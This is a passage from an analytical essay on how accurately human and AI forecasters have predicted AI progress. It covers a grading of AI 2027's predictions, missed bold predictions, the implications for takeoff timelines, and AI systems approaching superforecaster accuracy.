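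People who were watching closely did hardly better than the researchers. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted one in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported in June 2026 that the best model had got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that that summer the best human and AI forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem within the year.

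Under the Brier rule that panels use, a forecaster who gives a 5% chance to an event that happens gets a penalty of 0.90, compared with 0.25 for one who gives it 50%. One such miss could be bad luck, but luck is a less likely explanation when forecasters miss in the same direction on mathematics, programming and revenue.

This forecasting error matters for takeoff because it involves original research. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", the accumulated effort of many people, from progress by insight. They thought people could forecast grind fairly well but needed much wider margins for insight. For example, they took the age of the Riemann hypothesis as a hint that nobody was about to solve it. Forecasters who treated insight as a lasting barrier for AI were wrong about mathematics.

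They may still be right about AI research, where it is harder to check whether an expensive experiment is a good choice than to check a proof by computer. The mathematics results are good evidence against setting a very low limit on what AI can discover, but weaker evidence that it will soon direct research.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* erred slightly in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of events with the story's schedule. In February 2026 they put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the story's pace. By July, with more data, they thought 75% was closer.

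| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October 2025 |
| AI agents struggle to win widespread use as personal assistants | Correct, in Lifland and Kokotajlo's judgement |

The 65% figure depends on how the forecasters combined the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, but the mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%. The result for time horizons depends on which curve they compare with actual progress. AI progress almost exactly matched the path implied by their 2025 model, but reached only two-thirds of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error.

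The story came out in April 2025 and placed its takeoff in 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would come between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for that moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

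This is a good result for a story that many readers took as an extreme case, even allowing for its authors grading their own predictions. But the graded predictions all concern the run-up to the part that made the story famous, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence, which is still in the future. The group's record on AI's contribution to research is also mixed. Early in 2026 the story looked too fast on that measure, and by November the AI Futures Model, which replaced the story's calculations, looked too slow.

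### Predictions that came too early

Bold predictions by prominent people have a poorer record than Todd's summary suggests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August, five of its 12 had reached their deadline and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

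- Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025;
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

Five predictions chosen for their boldness can't establish anyone's accuracy, but some came much closer than others. Amodei's was fairly close, at least for his own company, where by its own count Claude was writing more than 80% of new code by June 2026. Hinton's was not close. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an August report that AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them, five years after his deadline. It also relays a report that Meta drew up plans to cut some teams by 60% and hand work to agents, then dropped them. Predictions of what AI can do in a laboratory have often been only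 months too early, but whether it replaces a profession also depends on hospitals, employers and untested parts of the job.

Vague wording makes some of these verdicts debatable. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents in 2025 would work more like employees, and Lifland and Kokotajlo rated that fairly accurate. The ledger lists Altman's similar prediction for the same year as a miss.

Todd rates company leaders well, perhaps because they see unreleased models months before anyone else. This helps them predict the next year, but helps much less with the period after that. If an AI that trains its own successor takes one to three times as long as Clark predicts, as Todd's rule suggests, it would arrive between the end of 2028 and early 2034, but the rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

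### From benchmarks to takeoff speed

The people who best predicted benchmark scores mostly extended a trend. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, says they gained their edge "simply by taking log-linear graphs seriously", meaning graphs on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Predicting an intelligence explosion means predicting that the line will bend upwards, and extending a straight line correctly doesn't show skill at that. Erdil and Kokotajlo could both have predicted every 2025 score correctly and still disagreed about whether AI research will speed itself up.

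Nobody can yet score the forecasts that matter most, those about a threefold acceleration and about the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

A takeoff also depends on what governments and companies do, and forecasters have been much worse at predicting that. Nardo reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents, and he roughly predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, and neither arrived on the scale he feared. *AI 2027* described China merging its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly decide how AI develops, so the skill at predicting technical progress that earned these forecasters their reputation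 will count for less.

Even taken at face value, the experts' better record on benchmarks changes the takeoff estimates only slightly. The pilot study's median probabilities for a threefold acceleration were 20% from experts and 8% from superforecasters, which average to 14%. Giving the experts twice as much weight would raise the average to 16%.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best people on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual people still took the top four places.

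In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) admits he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched skilled people on ForecastBench, its benchmark for forecasting. Forecasters had again expected progress to be slower. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

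Good Judgment has a financial stake because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but its objections are reasonable. The human baseline dates from 2024, and many questions concern sport, weather or share prices. New systems also enter every two weeks, so one may beat that baseline by luck. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment adds that the benchmark has few questions like those its clients ask, which concern new situations with little data.

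An AI can also do well on some questions by repeating the price it sees on a prediction market. *The copier line* compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had been shown, and 442 scored worse than the price. None demonstrably beat it. Copying would be little help in forecasting a fast takeoff, because the closest thing to a market price there comes from about 20 people betting play money.

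Most of these results also cover only a few months. All 297 questions in Metaculus's spring contest concerned events between January and May 2026. Current systems are too new for anyone to know how well they predict events five years away.

Many takeoff questions are also hard for AI because they are conditional, such as how much faster progress will be if AI takes over AI research. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Specialists he spoke to thought it had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters. Questions about cause and effect are harder to test because nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. The institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

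Alexander calls AI progress an anomaly because forecasting methods that work on other subjects seem to fail on it, although some experts he consulted doubt that there is a problem. A few months before AI solved a Millennium Problem, the best AI forecasters put the chance of that happening at 5%, the same estimate as the human forecasters they had caught up with. Their skill on ordinary questions didn't prevent the same mistake.
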